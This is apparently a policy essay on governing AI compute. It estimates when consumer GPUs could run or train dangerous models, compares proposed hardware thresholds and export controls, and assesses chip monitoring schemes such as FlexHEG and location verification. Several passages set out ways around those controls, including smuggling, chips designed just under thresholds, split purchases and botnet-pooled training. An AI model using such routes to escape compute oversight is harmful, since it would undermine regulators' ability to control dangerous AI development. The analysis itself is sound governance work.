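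The last direct measurement of the lag dates back to August 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that open models small enough for one high-end gaming card matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. A year later, Astral Codex Ten gives about the same lag for the largest open models, which need a whole cluster. It would be surprising if models 30 times smaller were no further behind. The two estimates are probably similar partly because small models do better on well-known tests than in long, unfamiliar work, since their developers can train them on similar questions.

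Model size gives another way to estimate the lag. Going from one terabyte to the 32 GB of a fast gaming card takes five halvings, and reaching the 8 GB of a mid-range card takes seven. If the size needed for a given ability halves every six months, the fast card can match the large open model two and a half years later, and the mid-range card three and a half years later. If it halves every three months, the lags are about 15 and 21 months. The halving times are assumptions, but even the shorter one gives a longer lag than the test scores imply.

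A cautious planner might therefore estimate that models able to run on a single graphics card are one to three years behind the frontier. By that estimate, a model of similar ability to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026, would run on a good gaming PC between spring 2027 and spring 2029. A government that considered Mythos-level hacking ability tolerable would count from a later model, but for one worried by weaker models, the date may already have passed.

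Limited speed is unlikely to delay a patient user for long. The fastest gaming cards read their memory at about 1,800 GB a second, so one card can run a 25 GB model at up to 70 tokens a second, or about 6 million a day. That is enough for a program to plan, write and test code continuously. But if the dangerous task required billions of tokens of trial and error, the user would need a cluster or a great many cards.

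This route is faster than the training route, with its sixfold rate. A home computer would be able to run a dangerous model years before it could train one, and when that happens depends on what developers release or fail to secure. A stolen copy would remove the wait for an open release, but someone would still have to shrink it to run on a home computer.

### Pooling many machines

Training across distant machines already works on a small scale. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on data-centre chips spread over three continents. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, by a standard rule. INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion tokens, so the run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. This roughly agrees with Astral Codex Ten's figure of 0.1% of frontier scale for the largest successful run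 of this kind.

Such runs rely on reducing the traffic between machines. In ordinary training, chips share their updates after every step and wait for one another. Engineers can instead let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before averaging the copies. They can also compress what the sites send. A full set of updates for a model with 500 billion weights is about a terabyte, which takes 22 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second. Compressing it a hundredfold cuts that to 13 minutes, which is a small delay if the sites send updates once a day.

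But this works only if each site can hold a full copy of the model. A home computer doesn't have enough memory for that, though a site with racks of H100s does. At 16 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes during training, so 500 gaming cards with 32 GB each would have to share a single copy. Each card would hold a few layers of the model, process a piece of text and pass the intermediate results to the next card. This exchange happens for every token and can't wait until the end of the day.

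The slowdown is easy to estimate. Suppose the intermediate result for one token is a list of 16,000 numbers at two bytes each. During training, a card has to send one such list forward and another back, or 64 kilobytes per token, so a connection that uploads 100 megabits a second can handle about 195 tokens a second. At six operations per weight per token, the 500 cards together do about 1.2 × 10¹� operations a second, or 2.3 × 10¹² each. This is about 2% of what each card could sustain in a data centre. Better compression of the intermediate results or a smaller model would raise that percentage.

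Limited memory therefore makes a manageable communication problem severe again. This is probably why Barnett suggests that capping the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to prevent training across many small clusters, if such training became practical.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A estimates one frontier run would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, or 325 to 650 million devices. On the central assumptions in the earlier count, these devices equal about 0.9 to 1.7 million H100s and could in theory perform roughly 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, about 100 times what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. Home machines could plausibly fall that far short of their theoretical speed. But Plan A appeared before Anthropic disclosed how little compute its models take, and if Plan A assumed larger runs, the share of devices needed today is lower than it estimated.

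The estimate will become outdated, even if it is right for 2026. The table assumes that the number of devices needed falls in proportion to the compute requirement, and that losses to memory and the network stay the same.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Time until 1.5–3 million devices are enough |
|---|---|
| 3× | about 5 years |
| 6× | about 3 years |
| 60× | about 16 months |

The number of machines needed matters because the main protection is the difficulty of using them secretly. Nobody could secretly enlist a tenth of the world's computers, but someone might manage a few million. Criminals have already used malicious software to take over millions of computers at a time, often without the owners noticing for months. Training would be easier to notice than sending spam because it keeps the processor and the network busy for weeks, but if a few million machines were enough, it would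 no longer require an effort on the scale of a national mobilisation.

Plan A's fallback is to cap or redesign consumer hardware when production nears twice its present level, which at current growth rates would be in the mid-2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten. Halving the compute requirement has the same effect as doubling the hardware, and if algorithmic progress reduces the requirement sixfold a year, it halves in less than five months. The mid-2030s date is therefore useful only under an agreement that also greatly slows algorithmic progress.

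backslashN draws a related conclusion from Anthropic's disclosure. Plan A would make new algorithms public, on the reasoning that only monitored clusters are big enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's authors assumed, unmonitored chips catch up sooner. Another commenter in the same discussion infers that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's authors modelled and that the pause could not last as long. This seems right for hidden accelerators, which have the memory for training. For phones and laptops the effect is weaker as long as the model stays too large for them.

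### Whether the savings reach small machines

All the dates for training depend on the assumption that savings measured in large data centres also appear in small runs, which they may not. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, are among those who doubt that scattered home computers will ever train very powerful models. They accept that malicious actors could probably still obtain small amounts of unregistered compute, but they expect the main source of international risk to be the most powerful models, which they think oversight of large clusters would still cover.

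Past efficiency gains support their view. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson's example is mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. In hypothetical numbers, it might make a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient.

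Davidson asks whether AI could improve itself rapidly with a fixed amount of hardware, and concludes that the dependence of efficiency gains on scale makes little difference to that question. A company might compare a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP using its 2026 methods with the 10²⁶ FLOP that its 2025 methods would have needed for the same result, and report a gain of about threefold. If it tested the new methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP instead, it might find a 2.5-fold gain. The bias is small because the two runs are close in size.

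In a year, a fast gaming card can perform only 1/32,000 of 10²⁶ FLOP, so gains that shrink as runs get smaller would largely disappear in a run small enough for the card. Ten innovations like the one in Davidson's example would together reduce the compute needed by a factor of about a million at the large scale, but only 2.6 at the small one. If most future progress is of this kind, sixfold a year is far too fast a rate for estimating when home training will become feasible, and the estimate of 9.4 years is also too early.

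The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees about much of this history but expects a different future. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he describes the 2017–18 switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, on which today's language models are built. The switch made a huge difference, which grew as models got bigger. Another gain came in 2022, when developers corrected a mistake in how they divided compute between model size and the amount of training text.

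Byrnes, however, expects researchers to move beyond Transformers to another kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, that needs far less compute. His main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the brain itself, which runs on about 20 watts and learns to reason and plan from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model reads. If he is right, the past rate of improvement can't be used to predict when ordinary machines will become dangerous. The compute requirement could stay high for years and then drop within months to what a few gaming graphics cards could supply.

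Byrnes's scenario faces two main objections. First, the brain shows that efficient learning is physically possible, but it evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much of that process researchers would have to repeat. Second, it is unclear how much computation a brain does, so an algorithm copied from it might still run badly on a graphics card. These objections don't show that the discovery is far off, but they make it hard to attach a probability to any particular year. A government might reasonably plan around the measured rates and treat Byrnes's scenario as a risk to watch for.

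Experiments could settle some of this disagreement. The most useful one would train models with the best methods of 2022, 2024 and 2026 at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP and compare the results. If the newer methods save as much compute in these small runs as in large ones, home training is on the schedule given by the single-card calculation. If the savings shrink steadily as runs get smaller, Aarne and Petrie's confidence looks justified. Davidson asks AI companies to publish such data, which they could collect with a tiny part of their compute.

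A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides some evidence that small training runs do improve. Since May 2024, entrants have competed to train a copy of GPT-2 with 124 million weights to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. By early 2025, they had cut the time on one eight-GPU server from 45 minutes to about three. Part of the gain came from using the chips more efficiently, which reduces training time but not the number of operations. Predicting text slightly better is also far from a dangerous ability. Still, a fifteenfold speedup in under a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that almost nothing helps at small scale.

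The main indicators for pooled training are the size of the largest run relative to the frontier and the kind of machine used. If the largest run grew from 0.1% to 1% of the frontier on data-centre chips, that would mainly increase the danger from undeclared accelerators. If a group trained a model with 100 billion weights on ordinary gaming PCs over home broadband, and kept even a tenth of the PCs' normal speed, the memory argument would be wrong and the estimated dates for consumer machines would need to be earlier.

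Byrnes's prediction is harder to test in advance. The clearest sign would be a new method that beats a well-tuned Transformer on a broad range of tasks with a hundredth of the data and compute, especially if it learned new skills without first training on much of the internet. A government could ask laboratories to report such results. But a lack of them would be weak evidence of safety, because Byrnes thinks an algorithm that works may follow one that seems unimpressive with little warning.

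## Choosing which machines to cover and which to exempt

If the threshold for covering machines is too high, somebody can train a dangerous model without oversight. If it is too low, inspectors spend their time on harmless owners, who then have a reason to resist. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as the threshold falls, because more people could then break the rules. Scher and colleagues still prefer a low one, since nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and setting the threshold too high could be catastrophic. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely would accept the added risk of a higher threshold to spare harmless owners from inspection.

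### The lines in four proposals

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include numerical limits. They are the MIRI draft agreement, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Some of the limits apply to the total operations in a training run and others to the speed of the hardware. The table converts speeds into the equivalent number of H100s at 16-bit precision.

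| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Hardware licensed or monitored above | Hardware banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |

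Al Ramiah and colleagues' cap would hardly affect a gamer with one fast card, a university laboratory with 32 H100s or a small AI firm with 200. On Scher and colleagues' optimistic assumptions about speed, the firm would need 19 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the laboratory ten years and the gamer about 1,000 years. Aguirre's limits would affect only the firm, and only if it spent those 19 months on a single run. Under Miotti and colleagues' limits, the firm would need a licence because it owns twice the permitted hardware.

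The MIRI draft would exempt the gamer but cover both the laboratory and the firm. They would have to keep their chips in a declared facility, which for a small cluster might mean moving them to a larger data centre and using them remotely. The laboratory could exceed 10²² FLOP in under four days, and any run above that size would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would see all the code and data and allow only methods on an approved list. Further training of models that predate the agreement would have a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* describes 16 H100-equivalents as about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, so the threshold would cover some academic AI laboratories and exempt others.

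The draft could also cover firms that do no AI work, because its test is whether the chips could train or run AI, regardless of how the owner uses them. It counts chips together if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if somebody networks them for a joint task. Under a strict reading, a visual-effects studio or gaming café with 50 of the fastest graphics cards would exceed the threshold. Neighbours with ordinary broadband would not, unless they pooled their cards for one job.

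The higher thresholds have become less effective. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a ban at 10²⁷ would have stopped few of them, if any, and only the licence requirement at 10²⁵ would have applied. Aguirre's hardware threshold also gives a regulator little time. A cluster just below 1,000 H100s, running at full speed, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months, while a cluster just below Miotti and colleagues' threshold would take three years. Under the MIRI draft, the largest exempt cluster would need two years to reach the level at which training is banned, but only a week to reach the level at which it is monitored.

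### Sixteen H100s in gaming cards

The number of gaming cards that equals sixteen H100s depends on which published speed the rule uses. Nvidia's RTX 5090 does about 419 trillion 16-bit operations a second in its faster mode and half that in the more precise mode that training often needs. Matching sixteen H100s therefore takes 38 cards in the faster mode or 76 in the more precise one. Counting a fast gaming card as a third of an H100 gives a round figure of 48.

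Few people would own 48 such cards by accident. IAPS puts the price of a high-end consumer card at less than a tenth of a data-centre GPU's, so 48 would cost up to about $150,000. At 500 watts each, they would draw 24 kilowatts, about as much as twenty average American homes. They would have slightly more total memory than sixteen H100s, but much slower links between cards. A threshold based on speed alone is therefore stricter on gaming cards than on accelerators.

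Nobody has counted owners by the size of their clusters, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of data-centre numbers that can serve as a rough guide. The midpoints of these estimates are about 670 sites above 10 megawatts and 17,000 above 0.1 megawatts, or 100 H100s. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold therefore covers about 26 times as many sites, or 1.6 times as many for each halving. The table extends this trend below 100 H100s. For thresholds under half an H100, it also includes gaming cards, assuming that 1% of the 300 million in use reach a quarter of an H100's speed, 10% reach an eighth and a third reach a sixteenth.

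| Line, in H100-equivalents | Fast gaming cards at the line | Sites or owners covered |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 60,000 |
| 8 | 24 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 12 | 170,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 270,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 450,000 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 700,000 |
| 1/4 | under 1 | 4 million |
| 1/8 | under 1 | 30 million |
| 1/16 | under 1 | 100 million |

The estimated numbers of owners could be too high, because many data centres contain few AI chips, or too low, because the data-centre counts omit clusters in offices and laboratories. The rate at which the number grows as the threshold falls is more reliable. Down to half an H100, each halving of the threshold adds about 60% more owners. The next halving multiplies the number of owners by about six, because it includes people who own a single gaming card.

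That makes the speed of the fastest gaming card a natural floor for the threshold, but the threshold could soon fall that low. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls sixfold a year, a threshold that starts at sixteen H100s and falls at the same rate will reach the speed of one fast gaming card in about 26 months. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, it will take three and a half years.

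### The case for exempting consumer GPUs

Aarne and Petrie, who work on the FlexHEG design, argue for exempting consumer GPUs. As described earlier, they believe that scattered home computers will never train very powerful models and that the main international danger comes from such models. If they are right, overseeing large clusters deals with most of the danger, and covering hundreds of millions of gaming cards as well would cost a great deal and add little safety.

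The doubt about scattered computers is well founded for now, since home machines lack the memory and fast links that large models need. But a buyer can put gaming cards in racks. On Scher and colleagues' optimistic assumptions about speed, about 10,000 fast cards could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and IAPS thinks a well-funded Chinese effort could collect far more cards than that within ten years. It judges the practical obstacles, such as driver software, card shape and lack of warranty support, to be manageable with a lot of engineering. Exempting every chip sold as a gaming product would therefore leave a large gap, but regulators could exempt anyone who owns only a few without creating one.

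The claim about the most powerful models is weaker, because it leaves out the harm someone could do by running a leaked model on one machine. But covering gaming cards would do little to prevent that harm, since one uncovered card would be enough to run the model. Aarne and Petrie's conclusion therefore holds even if that claim is false.

What counts as a large cluster also changes. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, about 3,200 H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If the compute needed for the same result falls sixfold each year, about 530 could do equivalent work a year later, and about 90 a year after that. A regulator could keep exempting home users throughout this period, but would have to lower the threshold repeatedly for everyone else.

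### Whether a gaming card is an AI chip

The MIRI draft judges a cluster by its total capacity, which is the safer course. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. Their definition covers chips designed mainly for AI, mentions GPUs by name and may extend to hardware that people can effectively repurpose, wording that fits a fast gaming card.

Supporters of a treaty compared the H100 with ordinary consumer processors and called it tens to thousands of times better at AI work. Critics objected that a gaming GPU was the proper comparison, because its owner would be affected by the rules first. A contributor to the text replied that the gap between an H100 and a top consumer card is probably less than tenfold. He expected the treaty to control the powerful desktop GPUs that Nvidia markets for AI, but wanted to leave the exact definition to its technical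 body. He thought losing the best consumer GPUs would be tolerable, while banning laptops would be very burdensome or impossible.

An H100 is about 20 times as fast as a mid-range gaming card and about 400 times as fast as an ordinary laptop processor. MIRI's estimate that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware is therefore too low, except for fast graphics cards.

Whether a gaming card counts as an AI chip makes little difference for a card already in somebody's home, because one card is far below the threshold. It matters much more for sales, because other articles of the draft apply to AI chips in any number. They require monitors to track every new AI chip until it is in a declared cluster, and anyone transferring a chip to give 14 days' notice and get official approval first. If gaming cards are AI chips, then on a literal reading shops could no longer sell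 them to gamers, and an owner would need permission to sell a used one.

Scher and colleagues probably don't intend this. In their notes, they ask governments only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, or purchases of more than three fast cards at once. But the articles contain no such minimum, so whoever writes the technical annexes would need to add one.

### A line that already runs through gaming cards

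US export controls already divide consumer graphics cards into two groups. They use a score called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The MIRI draft uses the same measure, and an H100 scores 15,840 on it. Under rules from October 2023, a chip not designed or marketed for data centres needs a licence for export to China if it scores 4,800 or more, about three-tenths of an H100's score. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored about 5,285, which is above that threshold.

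According to an IAPS account from about 2024, high-end gaming cards qualify for a special exception to the licence requirement, at the discretion of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls. They qualify because they are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". The law therefore considers how fast a card is and then what use its seller intended.

Nvidia responded to the speed test with the RTX 4090 D, a version for China with about a tenth fewer processing cores and a score just under 4,800. Any published threshold encourages chipmakers to design just below it. IAPS doubts that a technical definition yet exists that chip designers couldn't get around, and advises BIS to keep the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips until one does. It also recommends refusing the exception to blacklisted organisations and to any future gaming card that is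 highly suitable for large AI work.

A test based on how a chip is marketed is harder to evade by trimming cores, but it does not control what happens after the sale, when a workshop in China can still rebuild a gaming card for a data-centre rack. The buyer's total holdings would indicate the danger better, but an export official reviewing one shipment usually doesn't know what they are.

Washington has tightened the controls this year, mainly for data-centre chips, and none of the measures described here is aimed at gaming cards. In January, according to Astral Codex Ten, the government began requiring AI chipmakers to check their customers' identities and to have an outside laboratory confirm that each product is no faster than they report. A rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies,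 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. More measures may follow. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says Washington could bargain with China over the controls or enforce them more strictly, but that a middle path is more likely.

This order of priorities seems right. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is about the power used by a million H100s. A stockpile would need about three million fast gaming cards to match those H100s.

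### The surveillance dispute over Plan A

Critics say Plan A would create a surveillance state. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that "nobody would take your current laptop or cell phone away". The plan's duties fall on chip factories, large buyers and data centres. He compares them with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but which most other people barely notice. He guesses that Plan A would raise the chip industry's regulatory burden from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th. Even the plan's fallback for consumer hardware might mean only a tax, until manufacturers redesigned their chips so that the chips couldn't train AI.

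Some readers still objected that hobbyists buy old servers when they become cheap, so a fixed limit would eventually apply to powerful home machines. Others saw the redesigned chips as a restriction on their own computers, and doubted that the idea was possible because graphics and AI rely on the same kind of arithmetic. Defenders answered that AI accelerators have far more memory and much larger circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, so designers could make a chip that runs games well but is slow at training AI.

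Nvidia's existing limits on some consumer cards suggest that the defenders are right about this. But a slowed card can still train models. If a redesign made training ten times slower and the compute requirement fell sixfold a year, the falling requirement would cancel out the slowdown in about 15 months.

The LessWrong essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the surveillance risk lies in the data centres, where Plan A would give governments physical access to the text that passes through AI systems. According to the essay, the plan guarantees computing without stored records for only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million would have a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. Plan A would also ban new open-weight models, so anyone who wanted an up-to-date model would have to use the monitored computers.

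The critic has the stronger argument here. Consumer GPUs already provide about 15 million H100-equivalents, 150 times the computing power that has a full privacy guarantee, so exempting home machines would protect far more private computing than the guarantee does. But without new open models, those machines would run older and older AI. Alexander is right that people would keep their laptops. He acknowledges that banning new open models would be a real loss of freedom, but he does not count the ban as surveillance because nobody would search people's computers for models.

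In reply to the essay, one of Plan A's authors said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban and with much more private use. He also argued that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, since Plan A would spread advanced AI among more companies and countries. Dropping the ban would answer much of the privacy objection but also put more capable models on home machines, where no threshold can control their use.

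### Who would lower the line, and when

Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would review the threshold and could lower it, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. In an emergency, its director-general could lower the threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change. The draft gives countries 120 days to gather their clusters when the agreement begins, but sets no timetable for clusters added by a later change. If the owners of those clusters also got 120 days, an emergency change could expire before any of them had to comply.

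Plan A has less procedure. In its scenario, a dispute over a risky training method ends with the American president and Xi Jinping threatening each other until they reach a bargain. The essay's author doubts that either country would sign a deal with no better way to settle disagreements. The plan's author answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The policy researcher Séb Krier objected that a small elite would cap the world's computing power. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that the deal creates a central planner. Even so, two governments could set limits for owners everywhere, and a university or small firm in a third country would have little say.

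The US system is faster because BIS can act alone. But American rules only control what American companies may export and who may use those exports. They do not require Chinese owners to declare cards already in China.

Plan A's trigger for restricting consumer hardware, a doubling of production, is easy to measure but doesn't account for improvements in algorithms. Tests of what small training runs can produce would be a better trigger. The MIRI draft would let its technical body test new models, including those trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s can perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP turned out to be dangerous, the same two-year standard would require lowering the coverage threshold to 1.6 H100-equivalents, or about five fast gaming cards.

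Two other kinds of evidence would justify a review. If someone trained a large model on ordinary gaming PCs over home broadband, that would undermine the main reason for exempting them. A cluster of purchases just below the line would suggest that someone was splitting up a larger project. A lower line should expire unless the council renews it, so that officials have to keep showing why small owners need to be covered.

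## Replacing old machines with monitored ones

Once a government has decided which machines to cover, the least intrusive method is to require a governance feature in every new one and wait for the old ones to wear out. Nobody has to hand over a machine or let an inspector into their home. The total wait is the time until every new machine has the feature, plus the time it takes for machines sold before then to wear out.

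### What a monitored chip needs

FlexHEG, the sealed box with a supervisor processor, requires the most from chipmakers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists 25 requirements for it. The supervisor must be able to read the data the accelerator processes, keep accurate time, run whatever checks its overseers later agree on, and stop the accelerator. It also needs encrypted links to the supervisors of other chips, because a large training run uses thousands of accelerators and no single supervisor can monitor the whole run.

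The agreement determines what the box must do. If inspectors only want to know what a chip has done, tampering only has to leave marks that they can find later. If the owner has promised not to do something in future, the box must permanently disable the chip when somebody breaks in. Otherwise an owner who left the agreement could remove the supervisor and keep using the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against attackers with a state's resources among the problems that still need research.

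Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level backing. A 5% increase is $2,000 on a $40,000 accelerator but only $20 on a $400 gaming card, and that $20 probably wouldn't pay for an enclosure that detects intrusion. A cheaper feature, such as the secure boot and attestation that phones already have, is more realistic for consumer devices.

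Building the supervisor into the accelerator gives the best protection, but it needs the manufacturer's help and takes longest. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years. Using Epoch AI's data, they also estimate that an old generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one goes on sale. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work, or longer if the growth in computing power slows.

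Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies planned enormous data centres for 2025–2030 and might still be using that hardware well after 2030. With 2027 a few weeks away, no major chipmaker appears to have announced an accelerator with the supervisor and the enclosure. If manufacturers started now, the new designs would arrive between late 2027 and late 2030 and displace older chips at the frontier between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne also describe parts that a third party could add to existing designs, such as a replacement network controller, which would make monitored hardware available sooner.

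Other countries would also need a reason to trust the new chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors watch the factories and thoroughly test about one in every thousand finished devices. If somebody slipped 1,000 doctored chips into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 10,000 doctored chips, detection would be almost certain, but with 100 the chance would be under 10%. Sampling at this rate therefore works much better against a secret training cluster than against somebody who needs only a few chips.

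### Chips that report their location

A location check is much simpler. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a system of "landmark" servers that send signals to AI chips and time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance. A chip in Kuala Lumpur can answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, while one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, needs at least 17. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or its owner could leave another computer in Malaysia to reply in its place.

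IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds that software alone could do this, for under $1 million to set up and run for several years. For a larger system, the institute estimates 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Both sums are small compared with the value of the chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It favours signals from a central system, backed by physical inspections, and warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention.

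An overseer can use these checks to learn which country a chip is in, but not whether it is training a dangerous model. The checks therefore help detect smuggling and keep a registry accurate, but they can't replace a supervisor that reads the workload.

### The bills before Congress

The United States is close to requiring such checks on exported AI chips. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills, which are not yet law, to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott's was the last approval needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

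Of the three bills, only the Chip Security Act deals with chips after they leave the country. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. These two would affect who gets new chips and who can make them, but would not add governance features to any chip.

The Chip Security Act's deadlines have grown longer as the bill has moved through Congress. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the version introduced in May 2025 with the one a House committee passed in March 2026.

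| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Officials finish assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if officials approve them | Required | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

A June amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) keeps the one-year deadline for the first step. If the act becomes law this month on those terms, exported chips will need a basic mechanism by December 2027, and stronger ones may not follow until about the end of 2030. These are deadlines, so the Commerce Department could move faster.

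Under the March text, the basic mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as periodic on-site audits. The department could therefore satisfy the act by sending auditors to count chips, without building anything into them. Rehman objects that periodic audits are not necessarily unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to rearrange the racks before a visit.

The industry is divided over whether more is possible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put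 nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. But the company has since acted as if some tracking is practical. On 30 November, according to Faisal, it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require an advanced GPU to have a licence to operate, which the system would verify before the chip could connect. That would be much closer to the control FlexHEG's designers have in mind. The present act covers only exports, so it adds nothing to chips that stay in the United States or that China makes for itself.

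### Plan A's fallback for consumer chips

No bill before Congress would put AI monitoring into every new phone and PC, and Plan A wouldn't do so at first either. If production heads towards twice today's level, Plan A would fall back on capping consumer chips or redesigning them so that they can't train AI. Astral Codex Ten says governments could also combine the two, with cap-and-trade for ordinary chips and no limit on redesigned ones.

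Under cap-and-trade, a government would issue a fixed number of permits each year, and a manufacturer would need one for each unit of AI-capable computing power it sold. A company that had redesigned its chips could sell its spare permits to one that hadn't. The cap would have to count computing power instead of devices, or manufacturers could stay within it by selling fewer, faster chips. The scheme would raise prices for buyers. Scott Alexander expects the increase to be brief, holding demand at roughly its 2034 level until redesigned chips were ready.

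Aarne and Petrie suggest a cheaper variant, a small tax on consumer chips that can run any program or have very fast network links. The tax would give manufacturers a reason to sell machines more like game consoles. Most buyers would lose little, because they never use the extra abilities.

Neither scheme changes the machines people already own. In a steady market, the number of machines in use equals yearly sales multiplied by average life, so a cap at twice today's sales would let that number settle at about twice today's level. Redesign would eventually remove AI-capable machines, but it isn't expected to be triggered until the mid-2030s. If it then took three years, which Petrie and Aarne report is typical for a major change in a chip's architecture, the first safe models would go on sale around 2038. The delay that Plan A is meant to secure in *AI 2040* ends two years later.

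Aarne and Petrie doubt that restricting new consumer chips would hinder malicious actors much, since recalling the old, uncontrolled ones would be impractical. This objection is strongest when a restriction begins and weakens as old machines wear out, at a rate that depends on how quickly owners replace them.

### How fast old machines disappear

The simplest model assumes that the same percentage of old machines retires each year, whatever their age. The fraction R that remains t years after the mandate is

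R = e^(−t/L)

where L is the average life. With an average of six years, 10% of the old stock remains after 13.8 years and 1% after 27.6.

This is pessimistic if machines become likelier to fail, or to bore their owners, as they get older. Engineers often describe ageing with a Weibull distribution, and with its shape parameter set to 2 the yearly risk of retirement rises in proportion to age. The fraction remaining of a group bought on the day of the mandate is then

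R = e^(−(t/1.13L)²)

If machines last six years on average, 10% of those that are new when the mandate begins remain in use after 10.3 years and 1% after 14.5. The stock as a whole disappears faster because many machines are already old at the start. If sales have been steady, 10% of all machines in use when the mandate begins remain after 7.9 years and 1% after 12.3.

The best estimates of how long machines last would come from tracking individual machines until they are scrapped, but the earlier counts allow a rougher estimate. Dividing the 5 billion phones in use by yearly sales of 1.2 billion gives an average life of 4.2 years. The same calculation gives six years for PCs and 5.7 for ordinary servers. It can't confirm the five-year figure for graphics cards, because that figure was assumed in making the count. Accelerator sales are growing too fast for this method to work, but the largest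 cloud companies spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts, which suggests a life of about 5.5 years. A chip can still work for years after its owner has written it off.

| Class | Average life, years | 10% left, constant rate | 1% left, constant rate | 10% left, with ageing | 1% left, with ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 4.2 | 9.6 | 19 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
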